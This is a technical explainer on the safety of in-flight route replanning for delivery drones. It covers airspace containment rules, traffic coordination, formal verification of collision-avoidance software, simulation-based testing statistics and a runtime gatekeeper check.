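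When obstacles block every path within sensor range, the *P-CAL* algorithm reports failure, so the designer has to add a fallback. In simulations with randomly placed obstacles, full blockages became more common with more obstacles and much rarer with a second level of lanes. Extra lanes help less against a storm or an airspace closure, which can cover all of them.

Current practice is close to this design. Uncrewed aircraft typically follow predefined procedures for foreseeable events such as a lost radio link or low fuel, according to *Challenges and Opportunities in UAS Mission and Contingency Management* (Nagarajan, Dauer and Holzapfel, 2026), a survey centred on medium and large cargo drones. If the mission has to change, the remote operator usually uploads a new plan or picks one from a prepared list. The aircraft needs a safe way to wait, such as hovering or circling, while it receives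 the new plan. It may also check the plan against a database of no-fly zones before accepting it.

One of their examples is a proposed delivery service to an offshore wind farm. The drone asks the farm's operator for permission to enter, chooses from a list of routes, and flies a set holding pattern if the turbine is not ready. Its two contingency actions are to fly home and, as a last resort, to crash deliberately into the sea. A city has no equivalent of empty water, so an urban operator needs enough approved landing sites for the drone to reach one from any point on any route.

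### Free replanning inside an approved volume

A designer who approves a volume of airspace mainly has to show that the aircraft stays inside it, and doesn't have to predict which route the software will choose. A geofence monitor only compares position and speed with a boundary, so it is far simpler to verify than a planner. NASA's Safeguard is one such monitor, and the industry standard ASTM F3269 covers run-time assurance in general.

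The Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), the main method for assessing drone flights that need individual approval in Europe, uses nested zones. The drone normally flies in the *flight geography*. The *contingency volume* surrounds this and covers situations where the drone is off its plan but a contingency procedure can still bring it back or land it. Together they form the *operational volume*. If the drone leaves that volume, the flight has to end immediately, and the drone may come down in the *ground-risk buffer*, the surrounding strip of ground.

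The contingency volume has to be wide enough for the drone to stop inside it. Suppose the multirotor flies straight at the edge of its flight geography in a 3 m/s tailwind, so its ground speed is 18 m/s. If the monitor takes a second to react and its position estimate may be off by 3 m, the drone needs 18 m to react, 54 m to brake and 3 m for the error, or 75 m in all. In still air it needs 55.5 m. An operator who measured the stopping distance on a calm day would make the volume almost 20 m too narrow.

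The simplest rule in SORA makes the ground-risk buffer at least as wide as the aircraft's height above the ground. A multirotor that loses all power at 60 m falls for about 3.5 seconds. Ignoring air resistance, it travels 52 m sideways at 15 m/s but 63 m at 18 m/s, slightly more than the 60 m minimum. Drag would slow its sideways motion at first, but the wind also pushes the falling drone along, so a careful operator would calculate the width for the strongest permitted wind.

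#### Why containment is not enough

A contained aircraft can still hit a crane, because the geofence monitor checks only the boundary. Let $V$ be the approved volume, $O(t)$ the space taken up by obstacles at time $t$, and $C(t)$ the air from which a falling drone could hit a crowd. Containment establishes that the aircraft's position $x(t)$ is in $V$. A safe flight needs

$$x(t) \in V \setminus \bigl(O(t) \cup C(t)\bigr),$$

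which means inside the volume but outside the other two regions. Both of them can change after the approval, as the crane at Tolleson did.

Crowds can make a replanned route riskier than its approval assumed, even when the population data is correct. Suppose the multirotor's volume lies over a strip 6 km long and 200 m wide, with an average of 500 people per square kilometre, or 600 people in all. If 300 of them are at a market 50 m by 50 m, the density there is 240 times the average. An approval based on the average would be sound only if the flights were spread evenly over the strip, but a replanner that always takes the shortest clear path may cross the market every time.

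The software therefore needs rules for what it may fly over inside the volume, and the designer must decide whether a replan may relax them. Simões and de Oliveira, in *Towards real-time UAV path replanning based on photogrammetry and learning-based approaches*, present a planner that relaxes one. It is designed around Brazilian rules that require 30 m of horizontal distance from buildings and from people not involved in the flight. When a camera detects a person near the route, the planner draws a no-fly zone around them. If that zone overlaps the zones around buildings by more than 500 m², the planner reduces its radius to 20 m. The drone can then pass between the person and the building, 20 m from the person and as little as 10 m from the building. This compromise between two dangers breaks both limits the planner was meant to enforce, whereas hovering or turning back might have broken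 neither.

In flight, the same planner also drops the part of the pre-flight check that compares the route with terrain and surface heights. It replans in two dimensions and gives each new waypoint the altitude of the one before it. The algorithm has no step that checks this altitude against the ground or buildings below.

Simões and de Oliveira acknowledge that their detector missed more than a third of the people in its test images and that their planner considers only the nearest person it finds. They have tested the system only in simulation, where a new route took 18 seconds to arrive because the calculation ran on a ground server. At 5 m/s, the drone covers 90 m in that time, but it had only 15 m available.

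The volume must contain landing sites, because the fallback has to work inside it if the replanner finds no safe route there. The boundary can become a danger when the only clear field lies just beyond it, or when the drone can avoid a helicopter only by leaving the volume. The designer has to decide in advance whether staying inside the volume takes priority over landing safely or avoiding a collision.

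### Unrestricted replanning

Some missions have no useful set of alternates to approve. Nagarajan and colleagues give the example of a drone carrying relief goods into a disaster area. Floods may have changed the ground since anyone mapped it, the destinations may be unknown at take-off, and the radio link may be poor. A deliberate crash is not an option because nobody knows where it would be safe and the drone may be needed for the next delivery. The operator may know less about the area than the aircraft does, so waiting for instructions is not necessarily safer than letting the software decide.

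If no outer boundary limits where a replan can send the aircraft, the aircraft has to carry out every check that people would otherwise have made before flight, for any place it might go. It needs current airspace limits, population data and landing sites for the whole region within its range. If its world model is missing an item, no boundary limits the consequences. When no route meets every requirement, the software must give up either part of the mission or one of the requirements, and its designers have to specify which requirements it may never give up.

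Nagarajan and colleagues suggest ranking plans partly by how many landing sites stay within reach. Of two plans that complete the mission, the software would rank the one with more sites higher. This would help guard against detours that put a landing site out of reach. They also want aircraft to decide autonomously when to abandon a delivery, but found little research on such decisions for a single drone. They have not yet built and flown their own system.

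According to the earlier risk formula, using approved alternates over a city would reduce accidents, mainly by making unneeded replans less dangerous. In the formula's example, unneeded replans caused about 200 of the 259 accidents per million flights. If those replans used approved alternates, and only 0.1% of these were unsafe instead of 1%, they would cause about 20 accidents, and the total would fall to about 80. The 0.1% is illustrative, and would be too low if the alternates were as out of date as the original route.

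The designs can also be combined. The multirotor could try the approved alternates first, plan freely inside the volume only if all of them were blocked, and land if that failed too. It would then use its least-tested function only when the better-tested options had run out. However, each extra stage takes time, and the multirotor needs enough battery left to land.

### Agreeing the new route with other traffic

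A new route can be clear of every aircraft the drone can detect and still be unsafe, because other operators planned around the old one. In drone traffic management, operators submit their flight plans to service suppliers, companies that check the plans against each other for conflicts before take-off. Suppose the multirotor's detour would take it, at 09:11, through a block of air that another drone has reserved from 09:10 to 09:14. When the multirotor commits to the detour, the other drone may still be too far away for the multirotor's sensors to detect.

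ASTM F3548, an industry standard for exchanging plans between suppliers, describes each flight as a set of volumes with start and end times. If an aircraft leaves its volumes but the operator expects to bring it back, the flight becomes *nonconforming*. If the operator cannot bring it back, the flight becomes *contingent*, and the supplier shares the volumes where the aircraft might now go. Both states warn other operators, but neither approves a new route. For a planned change, the supplier checks the new volumes against other flights before the aircraft uses them. A replanner that commits to a new route before reporting it therefore turns a routine change into a departure from the agreed plan.

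A drone has no time to seek agreement before a tactical avoidance maneuver, and it cannot seek agreement at all if it has lost its radio link. Operators can file contingency plans in advance for these situations, as NASA had them do in its 2019 traffic-management trials in Reno and Corpus Christi. Jung and Nag report on 352 flights in *Automated Management of Small Unmanned Aircraft System Communications and Navigation Contingency*. Each contingency plan gave a reason, such as a lost link, and an action, such as returning to the launch site. Where relevant, it also gave a landing area or a holding altitude.

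Operators reported 116 abnormal situations but activated a contingency plan in 33 of them, or 28%. NASA had scripted some of the events and told operators to act as if they had happened, so the figure is not a rate for real emergencies. It still shows how easily the aircraft's response can diverge from the shared plan. A drone typically flew home by itself after a few seconds without contact, while the operator reported the problem to a flight director, who informed the supplier.

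Jung and Nag recommend that operators and suppliers agree on thresholds for a lost link or poor navigation, so that the supplier can activate the right plan automatically. The drone would land if the problem lasted beyond a set time, which in the trials was 300 seconds for a drone that had stopped receiving commands. The multirotor can fly 4.5 km in that time, so other operators need to know from the start where it is heading. Nagarajan and colleagues similarly note that lost-link procedures may be predictable to the operator who programmed them but not to other airspace users who don't know that the link has failed.

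### The rules in December 2026

Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947 defines an *autonomous operation* as one in which the remote pilot cannot intervene. Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes an *automatic* drone as one that flies routes the operator set before take-off, with a pilot who can take over if something unforeseen happens. EASA excludes autonomous drones from the open category, which covers low-risk flights without individual approval, but they can fly in the two higher-risk categories.

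A drone that changes its own route under a pilot's supervision is not autonomous under the regulation, because the pilot can intervene, but its route was not set before take-off either. In practice, the pilot may not be able to intervene in time, as when the multirotor has 1.5 seconds to start braking. An operator applying for approval should therefore list which route changes a pilot can stop in time and which the aircraft will complete alone.

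SORA 2.5, the current version of the method, has three levels of containment: low, medium and high. The required level depends on factors such as the aircraft's size and how many people live or gather in the area next to the operation. This adjacent area extends as far as the aircraft can fly in three minutes, with a minimum of 5 km and a maximum of 35 km. The multirotor covers 2.7 km in that time, so the 5 km minimum applies.

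At the low containment level, no probable failure may take the aircraft out of its operational volume. More demanding levels also require protection against leaving the ground-risk buffer, including after a single failure, and recognized development standards for software whose errors could take the aircraft beyond the buffer. Those standards apply to the replanner if nothing can stop it from steering the aircraft out of the buffer. If an independent geofence monitor can override the replanner, the standards can apply to the monitor instead. Meeting the containment requirement does not show that a new route inside the volume is safe, because SORA assesses the risks to people and other aircraft there in separate steps, using the information available at approval.

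In early December 2026, the main US rule, Part 108, was still a proposal. It would allow routine flights beyond the operator's sight, which until now have needed case-by-case exemptions. The FAA published the proposal on 7 August 2025 and had until 7 December 2026 to issue the final rule, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. The White House office that reviews regulations had been examining it since 10 July. A senior transport official said the final version would be very close to what was already public, according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*. Operators still cannot rely on the rule until the FAA issues it.

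According to FedScoop, the FAA's proposed Part 108 rule covers operations, manufacturing, separation distances, authorizations, security, information-sharing and record-keeping. FedScoop's list has no separate item for automated route changes, so any limits on them would have to come from these broader requirements. The proposal also covers supporting services such as traffic management, according to AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule*.

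Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (2026) explains that, under the proposed right-of-way rules, a drone would generally have priority over a crewed aircraft unless that aircraft broadcasts its position or is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport. The drone would also lose priority in the controlled airspace around busier airports and over the most densely populated areas. A detour could therefore take a drone out of an area where it has priority and into one where it must give way. If the replanner treats priority as fixed for the whole flight, each aircraft may expect the other to give way.

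### Dynamic certification

Rules like these mostly grant permission before an operation, when nobody yet knows how the replanner will behave in service. *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022) proposes a permission that changes as evidence comes in. A regulator would approve specific uses in specific contexts, such as parcel delivery over a suburb, and revise these approvals throughout the system's life. The paper compares this to the way US regulators approve a drug for limited uses first and extend the approval as evidence accumulates.

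Testing would have three stages. Engineers would begin with models and laboratory tests, then try the system in controlled real settings, where they would look for conditions that make it fail. The third stage would be supervised service, limited to the approved pairs. If anything unexpected happened at any stage, engineers could return the system to an earlier one.

Their worked example is a delivery drone that must land on the spot if it loses its radio link, and could land on a delivery robot moving about on the ground. The model has one probability for losing the link and another for regaining it. When the team assumed the two were equal, the drone had at least about a 93% chance of delivering without an incident. If tests showed they differed, the engineers would recalculate the result using both values. A regulator could then set a limit on the chance of losing the link, for example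 15%, which the drone might meet in a suburb but not among tall buildings.

The team also considers letting the drone land only on rooftops in the city. In the model, this removes the hazard no matter how unreliable the link is, but the drone may have to wait on a roof for a long time, so the engineers would have to add battery charge to the model. The example uses a small grid of street intersections and no real flights, so it illustrates the procedure but doesn't show that the procedure would catch a dangerous replanner.

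A regulator might at first let the multirotor switch only to approved alternate routes over suburbs, and later let it replan freely inside a set volume of airspace if the flight logs supported it. Each context would need its own estimates of the chance of an unneeded replan and the chance of an unsafe new route. The replanner would also have to stay within the limits of the approved context, because a detour could take a drone approved for suburbs into the city centre.

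To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of unneeded replans lead to an unsafe route, an operator needs to observe about 300 unneeded replans with no unsafe result. If 2% of flights include an unneeded replan, that takes about 15,000 flights in each context. The operator might have to start the count again after a software update that changes how the planner chooses routes.

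## Verifying and testing the planner before flight

Before an aircraft has flown with a replanner, there are no flight logs to show how often it makes flights less safe, but engineers can prove properties of the planner or test it in simulation. A proof covers every situation that fits its assumptions, including those nobody thought to test. Testing can reveal that an assumption is wrong, though it covers only the situations engineers simulate.

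### What a proof can cover

A formal proof needs a *model*, which describes the system and its surroundings mathematically, and a *specification*, which states exactly what the system must do. Verification either shows that every behaviour the model allows meets the specification or finds a counterexample. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) points out that the guarantee applies to the model, not the actual system.

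Proving that a planner's search works well is hard because the input can be any environment with any set of constraints, and checking the output is itself an optimization problem, as Choudhury, Arora and Scherer explain in *The Planner Ensemble and Trajectory Executive*. A narrower property is easier to prove, such as that every route the planner returns stays at least 10 m from every mapped obstacle. If a short final check enforces this property, engineers can verify the check without analysing the search. Choudhury and colleagues took this approach with an autonomous helicopter, where a small module designed to be verifiable chose among the routes that several planners proposed.

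Components that are correct on their own can still fail together. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a self-driving car with a path planner, a safety system that braked hard if the car strayed from its path near an obstacle, and a controller that limited how quickly the car could steer at low speed. On a sharp turn beside a concrete barrier, the steering limit made the car run wide towards the barrier. The safety system then braked, which tightened the steering limit, and the car could get stuck lurching in the intersection. The cause was an unfortunate choice of parameters, which a proof about the planner alone would not have revealed.

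### DAIDALUS and the straight-line assumption

DAIDALUS is NASA's detect-and-avoid software and the reference implementation for DO-365, the US industry standard for such systems. It determines whether two aircraft are *well clear* of each other, which NASA defines by thresholds on distance and time. It also predicts when they will stop being well clear, calculates which manoeuvres would keep them apart, and sets an alert level.

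Muñoz, Narkawicz and colleagues report in *DAIDALUS* that they specified the algorithms mathematically, proved them correct with a theorem prover, and checked the software against the formal models. The proof shows that the algorithms compute what the definitions require. For example, if they predict no loss of well clear in the next three minutes, none will occur as long as the assumptions hold.

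The team also proved properties of the definition of "well clear". NASA lists three:

- With suitable thresholds, the protected volume is larger than the one TCAS uses.
- Both aircraft reach the same conclusion about whether they are well clear.
- If neither aircraft manoeuvres, there is at most one period in which they are not well clear.

The last property matters to a replanner because a conflict that disappears and returns could trigger repeated changes of route. For distance alone, it follows from simple algebra. If the other aircraft has relative position $s$ and constant relative velocity $v$, the squared distance after time $t$ is

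$$\lVert s + tv \rVert^2 = \lVert s \rVert^2 + 2t\,(s \cdot v) + t^2 \lVert v \rVert^2.$$

Unless $v$ is zero, this is an upward-opening parabola, so the distance can fall below a threshold and rise above it only once. The full definition also includes time thresholds, which make the proof harder. The three properties helped experts reject two of the three candidate definitions.

According to NASA, the prediction assumes that neither aircraft manoeuvres. Suppose the delivery multirotor follows another drone 60 m ahead at the same 15 m/s. Their relative velocity is zero, so a straight-line prediction shows no conflict. If the drone in front then brakes at 3 m/s² and hovers, the multirotor reaches it 6.5 seconds after the braking starts. The original prediction is no longer valid, but frequent recalculation would soon reveal the danger.

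A replanned route usually contains turns, so the replanning aircraft also breaks the assumption of straight-line flight. A straight-line check made when the aircraft commits to the route covers only the part before the first turn.

*GURU* (2026) simulates an aircraft that has to avoid airborne fragments. DAIDALUS received the fragments' positions and velocities every second and turned the aircraft, but at some of the sampled times the aircraft was still closer to them than the limits of 2 km horizontally and 500 m vertically. A separate planner that forecast the fragments' curved paths avoided these violations. DAIDALUS's assumption that the fragments travel in straight lines probably explains much of the difference, although this is only one example.

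Engineers can also introduce errors when they turn a verified algorithm into code. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes a tool that checks whether a monitor's code matches its specification. One of its case studies is a well-clear monitor.

### ACAS X and its counterexamples

ACAS X, the FAA's planned successor to TCAS, tells pilots to climb or descend, choosing its advice from a large table that software optimized in advance. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) worked out the relative positions and speeds at which that advice is safe and proved the result with a theorem prover. Advice is safe if the aircraft never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same time. The basic model assumes that the pilot follows the advice and the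 other aircraft keeps a constant velocity.

A simplified case shows how such a condition arises. Two aircraft approach at the same height, and one receives an instruction to climb. It accelerates upwards at $a$ until it reaches a climb rate $w$, then holds that rate. The time it needs to gain a height $h$ is

$$t = \frac{h}{w} + \frac{w}{2a},$$

provided it reaches the full climb rate before gaining that height. With $h$ = 100 feet, $w$ = 25 feet per second and $a$ = 8 feet per second squared, $t$ is about 5.6 seconds. The advice is safe if the other aircraft needs longer than that to come within 500 feet horizontally. If the pilot takes 5 seconds to respond, the requirement rises to 10.6 seconds. If the other aircraft starts the same climb at the same moment, the two never separate vertically and the condition is worthless.

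In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) compared their theorem with the version of ACAS X then under development and reported cases in which the system's advice conflicted with it. These cases give the designers specific encounters to examine, which they might never find by random sampling. A conflict does not mean that real aircraft would collide, since a real pilot or intruder may behave differently from the model.

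*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) removes much of the restriction on the other aircraft by treating the encounter as a game in which both aircraft make their own decisions. It proves that, under certain conditions, one of them always has a manoeuvre that prevents a collision. Engineers would still have to show that the software chooses that manoeuvre.

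### A correct proof and a wrong map

All these proofs take the positions of aircraft and obstacles as given. Let $M$ be the air that the map marks as occupied and $W$ the air that is really occupied. A proof about the planner can establish that every route $T$ it returns is clear of $M$. For the flight to be clear of real obstacles, the map must also include all of them:

$$T \cap M = \varnothing \ \text{ and } \ W \subseteq M \quad\Rightarrow\quad T \cap W = \varnothing.$$

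If a crane is missing from the map, the second condition is false, and the multirotor can hit the crane even though the theorem about the planner is true. Known sensor errors are easier to handle. *Sensor Uncertainty Mitigation and Dynamic Well Clear Volumes in DAIDALUS*, by Narkawicz, Muñoz and Dutle, extends the DAIDALUS software to allow for sensor uncertainty. A wider margin can compensate for a position that is 5 m off, but not for an aircraft that the sensors missed.

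If the map shows a crane that isn't there, both conditions can hold even though the multirotor gives up a safe route for one it may not have enough battery to complete. A proof of obstacle clearance does not show whether the aircraft should have left its old route. To cover that, the specification would have to compare the two routes on every safety check, using the true state of the world, which is available only in a test environment.

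### Searching for layouts that make the planner fail

In search-based testing, software looks for situations where the planner performs badly. It places obstacles in a simulator, runs the flight and records how close the drone came to them. It then moves, resizes or rotates the obstacles, keeps the changes that brought the drone closer, and repeats.

Researchers have studied PX4-Avoidance intensively in this way. This open-source system uses a camera to add obstacle avoidance to PX4, a widely used drone autopilot. It checks the waypoints that the autopilot would otherwise follow and replaces those too close to an obstacle. Since 2024, software-testing conferences have run competitions for programs that generate difficult obstacle layouts for it. The goal is to make the drone crash or deviate significantly from its path, according to ICST's *UAV Testing Competition*.

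Entrants place boxes in an area of 70 m by 40 m. A test is *critical* if the drone comes within 1.5 m of a box, and closer passes score more points. The score also falls with the square of the number of boxes, which rewards simple layouts. Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026), in *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, recalculated the scores for 2024 to 2026 from public records and added their own new generator. They did not organize the competitions, so their scores are not the official standings. The 2026 comparison covers three missions, with up to 20 tests scored for each.

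| Generator | Critical tests among those scored | Combined rank value (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent-UAV-Gen | 43 of 56 | 5.50 |
| Shrinah and colleagues' generator | 58 of 60 | 6.50 |
| TLQD | 21 of 60 | 8.25 |
| Surrealist | 21 of 53 | 9.75 |

TLQD found fewer critical cases than the two leading generators but produced by far the most varied flight paths. Shrinah and colleagues produced the most varied box layouts, but their flight paths ranked only third or fourth out of four for variety. A large set of different layouts may therefore expose the same weakness repeatedly.

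None of these figures is a failure rate for PX4-Avoidance. Shrinah and colleagues generated 2,716 layouts at random within set constraints, and 265 (10%) were critical. They used the results to train a neural network to predict the drone's closest approach, then simulated layouts that the network rated dangerous. Of 900 such simulations, 375 (42%) were critical. The two sets used different missions, but the increase probably comes mostly from choosing harder layouts.

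Another 73 of the 900 flights exceeded the 500-second limit. They do not count as critical, but a real drone that cannot find its way past an obstacle may run out of battery.

Full simulations often take several minutes per flight, so *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (2025) screens layouts with a simplified simulator that runs about ten times faster.

#### Whether the original route was safe

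The competition scores depend on how close the drone came to a box, not on whether it would have been safer flying straight on. Suppose a box blocks the planned line and the drone steers around it with 80 cm to spare. In a second flight that takes equally long, the box stands 4 m to the side of the line, but the drone swerves towards it and passes at 80 cm. Both flights earn the same score, even though the planner prevented a collision in the first and made a safe flight dangerous in the second.

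Researchers could separate these cases without running another simulation. Shrinah and colleagues published their random layouts and results, all for a mission with a single straight flight path. For each of the 265 critical layouts, a short program could calculate the distance from that path to the nearest box. Where that distance exceeds 1.5 m, the drone left a straight path that met the safety distance and flew one that did not.

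### Erratic flying as a warning of danger

If planners become erratic before they fail, engineers could use this as a warning sign. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on about 5,000 simulated PX4-Avoidance flights among fixed boxes. Its search favoured layouts in which the drone flew close to the boxes and took different paths on repeated runs of the same flight.

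Three researchers then labelled 731 flights by hand. They called a flight unsafe if the drone came within 1 m of a box, or within 3 m on a path that looked likely to end in a collision. They called a flight uncertain if the drone moved erratically or inconsistently.

The team also built an automatic detector called Superialist. It uses only the commanded heading, because this drone has a single forward camera and turns repeatedly when it is looking for a way through. The detector uses an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its input, which was trained on 5-second stretches of normal heading commands. A large error in reproducing new commands means that they differ from normal ones, and the detector reports uncertainty if the error stays high over several stretches.

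| Measure | More varied layouts (189 flights) | Earlier layouts (542 flights) |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe flights | 25 | 138 |
| Share of uncertain flights that were unsafe | 50% | 74% |
| Share of unsafe flights that were uncertain | 64% | 89% |
| Share of flights with a warning that were unsafe | 43% | 74% |
| Share of unsafe flights with a warning | 52% | 87% |

The detector found 84% and 93% of the uncertain flights in the two sets. It was worse at predicting danger because many drones showed uncertainty and then found a safe path, while others flew into danger without showing any. On the more varied layouts, it gave no warning in 12 of the 25 unsafe flights.

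On average, the first warning came 50 seconds before the drone passed within 1 m of a box in one set and 42 seconds before in the other. At the first warning, the drone was about 3.5 m from the nearest box, so it must have been moving slowly or hovering. The delivery multirotor covers 3.5 m in about a quarter of a second at cruising speed, so these warning times do not apply to it.

The warnings would also be less reliable in ordinary service, where unsafe flights are rarer. In both sets, about 10% of safe flights produced a warning. If that rate held where one flight in 1,000 was unsafe, fewer than 1% of the flights with warnings would be unsafe. Open airspace should produce fewer false warnings than a simulator full of boxes, but false warnings could still greatly outnumber true ones.

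The labels do not show whether the original route was safe. PX4's logs would help, because they record both the autopilot's original waypoints and the replacements from the avoidance software. Replanning because of a false report may also produce no erratic behaviour. For example, if the map shows a crane that isn't there and a clear detour around it, the aircraft may fly the detour smoothly.

### Flying the same mission with and without replanning

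A paired test measures induced risk directly, by extending the with-and-without comparison from collision-avoidance studies to whole flights. Engineers simulate each flight with the replanner on and off, keeping the weather, obstacles, traffic and incoming reports the same, and count the flights that only replanning made unsafe. With the probabilities from the earlier risk example, 100,000 pairs would give roughly these results:

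| | Safe with replanner | Unsafe with replanner |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe without replanner** | 99,880 | 20 |
| **Unsafe without replanner** | 94 | 6 |

The replanner prevents 94 accidents and causes 20.

The simulator has to keep the true world separate from the planner's model of it. If the planner always receives correct obstacle positions, the test will never produce a detour around a crane that does not exist. Engineers should therefore include stale reports, shifted positions and missing obstacles in the planner's data at realistic rates. Runs with and without replanning should use the same tactical avoidance and fallback, so that the comparison measures only the effect of replanning. Each run must continue until the aircraft lands, because a detour may clear every obstacle and still use too much of the battery.

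Random variation complicates the count. Khatiri and colleagues ran each layout nine or ten times because the same drone could pass a layout in one run and fail it in the next. If a replanner had no effect on safety and 5% of flights failed by chance, comparing single runs with and without it would still show 4.75% of flights getting worse and the same share getting better. Using the same random wind and sensor noise in both runs reduces this problem but cannot eliminate it, because the two aircraft detect different things once their paths separate. For close cases, engineers need to run both versions repeatedly and compare the failure rates.

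In real flight, an aircraft can follow its approved route while the replanner runs without permission to change it. Engineers later check each candidate trajectory against the actual obstacles, wind and population. This gives evidence from real conditions without exposing anyone to an untested route. It works best for the first candidate of a flight, because after that the aircraft is no longer where the replanner would have taken it.

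### How many safe replans are enough

Suppose each replan has the same chance $q$ of being unsafe, and the results are independent. The chance of $n$ safe replans in a row is $(1-q)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that $q$ is below 1 in 1,000, an operator needs enough replans that such a run would have less than a 5% chance if $q$ were 1 in 1,000:

$$0.999^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995.$$

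That is about 3,000 replans with no unsafe results. If the operator decides in advance to allow one unsafe result, the test needs about 4,740 replans, or about 6,300 to allow two.

A replanner that meets the target can still fail this test by chance. If it produces an unsafe route once in 10,000 replans on average, it has a 74% chance of completing 3,000 replans without one. At once in 2,000, which also meets the target, the chance is 22%.

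In the earlier example, 2% of flights included an unneeded replan, so collecting 3,000 unneeded replans would take about 150,000 flights. Needed replans occurred about once in 1,050 flights, so collecting 3,000 of them would take more than 3 million flights. If an operator pooled the two kinds, very few of the 3,000 could be needed replans, and the result would mostly describe how the software behaves when nothing is wrong.

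The replans must come from the conditions of real use and must be reasonably independent. If an operator collects 3,000 replans at 30 construction sites, and all the replans at a site succeed or fail together, it effectively has 30 trials. If none of them fail, they show only that the failure rate is below about 10%.

Simulated replans do not count directly towards the 3,000 because they are drawn from simulated conditions, which may differ from real ones. A million safe replans in a simulator without hoist ropes provide no evidence about whether the planner avoids them. Before counting simulated replans, engineers have to show that simulated and real flights give similar results under the same conditions, and that those conditions occur about as often in the simulator as in service.

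For this purpose, studies of airborne collision avoidance use *encounter models*, which describe statistically how aircraft meet. These models may not apply in every setting, and *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone* (2026) cites a study of how well existing ones work at low altitude. A model for testing a replanner would also need to include how often false reports, new cranes and changes in wind occur.

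Adversarial cases are even less representative because they are selected for being difficult. Suppose a certain type of layout causes an unsafe replan 42% of the time but occurs in only one of every 10,000 real replans. It adds about 1 in 24,000 to the overall rate of unsafe replans. Engineers cannot convert the 42% into a risk without knowing how common the layout is. A search that finds no failures is also inconclusive, since it may have missed the layouts that cause them. When a search finds a failure, engineers should still fix it and keep the case as a test for later versions.

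### Learned planners and language models

Some planners use a neural network, trained on examples or by trial and error, instead of hand-written rules. Engineers can prove some properties of a trained network. Reluplex, one of the tools that *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) cites, tries to prove that every output for a given range of inputs meets a condition, or to find an input that breaks it. The condition might be that the network never advises "no action needed" when another aircraft is close and approaching head-on.

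Such a condition covers one decision, but avoiding a collision takes a sequence of them. *Analyzing the Closed-Loop Performance of Detect-And-Avoid Systems* (2023) cites a study by Bak and Tran of a neural network that compressed the decision table of an early prototype of ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for uncrewed aircraft. Bak and Tran analysed whole encounters, assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed every instruction immediately, and an intruder that flew straight. Even under these favourable assumptions, they found encounters that ended in a collision.

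Learned models can also lose accuracy outside their training conditions. Shrinah and colleagues chose tests with a network that predicts the closest approach but does not plan routes. In simulation, its typical error was 0.50 m on layouts like those it had trained on. Because it had trained only on missions that crossed the obstacle area once, its error rose to 1.35 m on missions with two crossings and 1.46 m on missions with three. Those errors are almost as large as the 1.5 m safety distance. A learned replanner trained on simple routes could go wrong in a similar way on a route that doubles back.

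Language models can write flight programs from plain-language instructions. Wizwand's *UAV Code Generation on PX4 controller in Gazebo*, a leaderboard that collects published results, lists success rates from December 2025 for a simulated PX4 drone. When two OpenAI models wrote the program directly, o3-mini succeeded in 55% of cases and o4-mini in 25%. With a framework that corrected the programs, the rates rose to 86.7% and 93.3%. The leaderboard is weaker evidence than the original study, and the rates are probably out of date because both models are well behind current ones.

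The leaderboard also gives o4-mini with the correction framework a completeness score of 96.9%. If a successful program counts as 100% complete, the failed ones completed a little over half of their task on average. This suggests that they began correctly and went wrong partway, so a reviewer who checked only the first few commands could miss the error. The success rates are all multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests that each comes from 60 trials. If so, even the best result would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 15%.

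These figures measure whether a program completed its task, not whether the model would keep a safe route. A paired test could measure that by giving the model a safe route with irrelevant or false reports, then counting how often it changes the route and how often the new route is worse. In the earlier example, where 1% of new routes were unsafe, a replanner stopped being worthwhile once it replaced more than about 9.4% of safe routes. If one new route in 15 were unsafe, matching the lowest failure rate on the leaderboard, that limit would fall to about 1.3%.

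## Checking a new route before the aircraft commits to it

Preflight tests miss some unsafe routes, so the aircraft also has to check each new route in flight. The most direct way to avoid replacing a safe route with an unsafe one is to keep the last trajectory known to be safe until a new one passes the check. The check should accept a trajectory only if both the trajectory and the fallback it ends in are safe.

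Suppose every trajectory the delivery multirotor commits to ends with a stop in air already confirmed to be clear. If the aircraft then rejects a detour around a real crane, it will hover in front of the crane instead of hitting it.

### How gatekeeper tests a candidate

Agrawal, Chen and Panagou (2022), in *gatekeeper*, turned this rule into an algorithm of the same name. It runs between the planner and the autopilot and works with any planner. Each cycle has five steps:

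1. The planner proposes a new plan, which may be unsafe or even impossible to fly.
2. The software simulates the aircraft following that plan for a time $T$ and then switching to the fallback.
3. It checks that the whole simulated path stays in air known to be safe and ends in a state the aircraft can hold.
4. It repeats this for other values of $T$ and commits to the path with the largest $T$ that passes.
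5. If no value of $T$ passes, the aircraft continues on the trajectory it committed to earlier, including the fallback at its end.

Let $\mathcal{S}(t)$ be the set of safe states at time $t$, where a state includes position and speed. The aircraft can identify only part of this set, $\mathcal{K}(t)$, from its map and sensors. A *backup set* $\mathcal{C}(t)$ is a subset of $\mathcal{S}(t)$ that the aircraft never leaves once it is inside and flying the fallback. For a multirotor among fixed obstacles, this could be every state in which it hovers in clear air.

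With time measured from the start of the cycle, the *candidate trajectory* for a switching time $T$ is

$$p_T(t) = \begin{cases} \text{the new plan}, & 0 \le t < T, \\ \text{the fallback}, & t \ge T. \end{cases}$$

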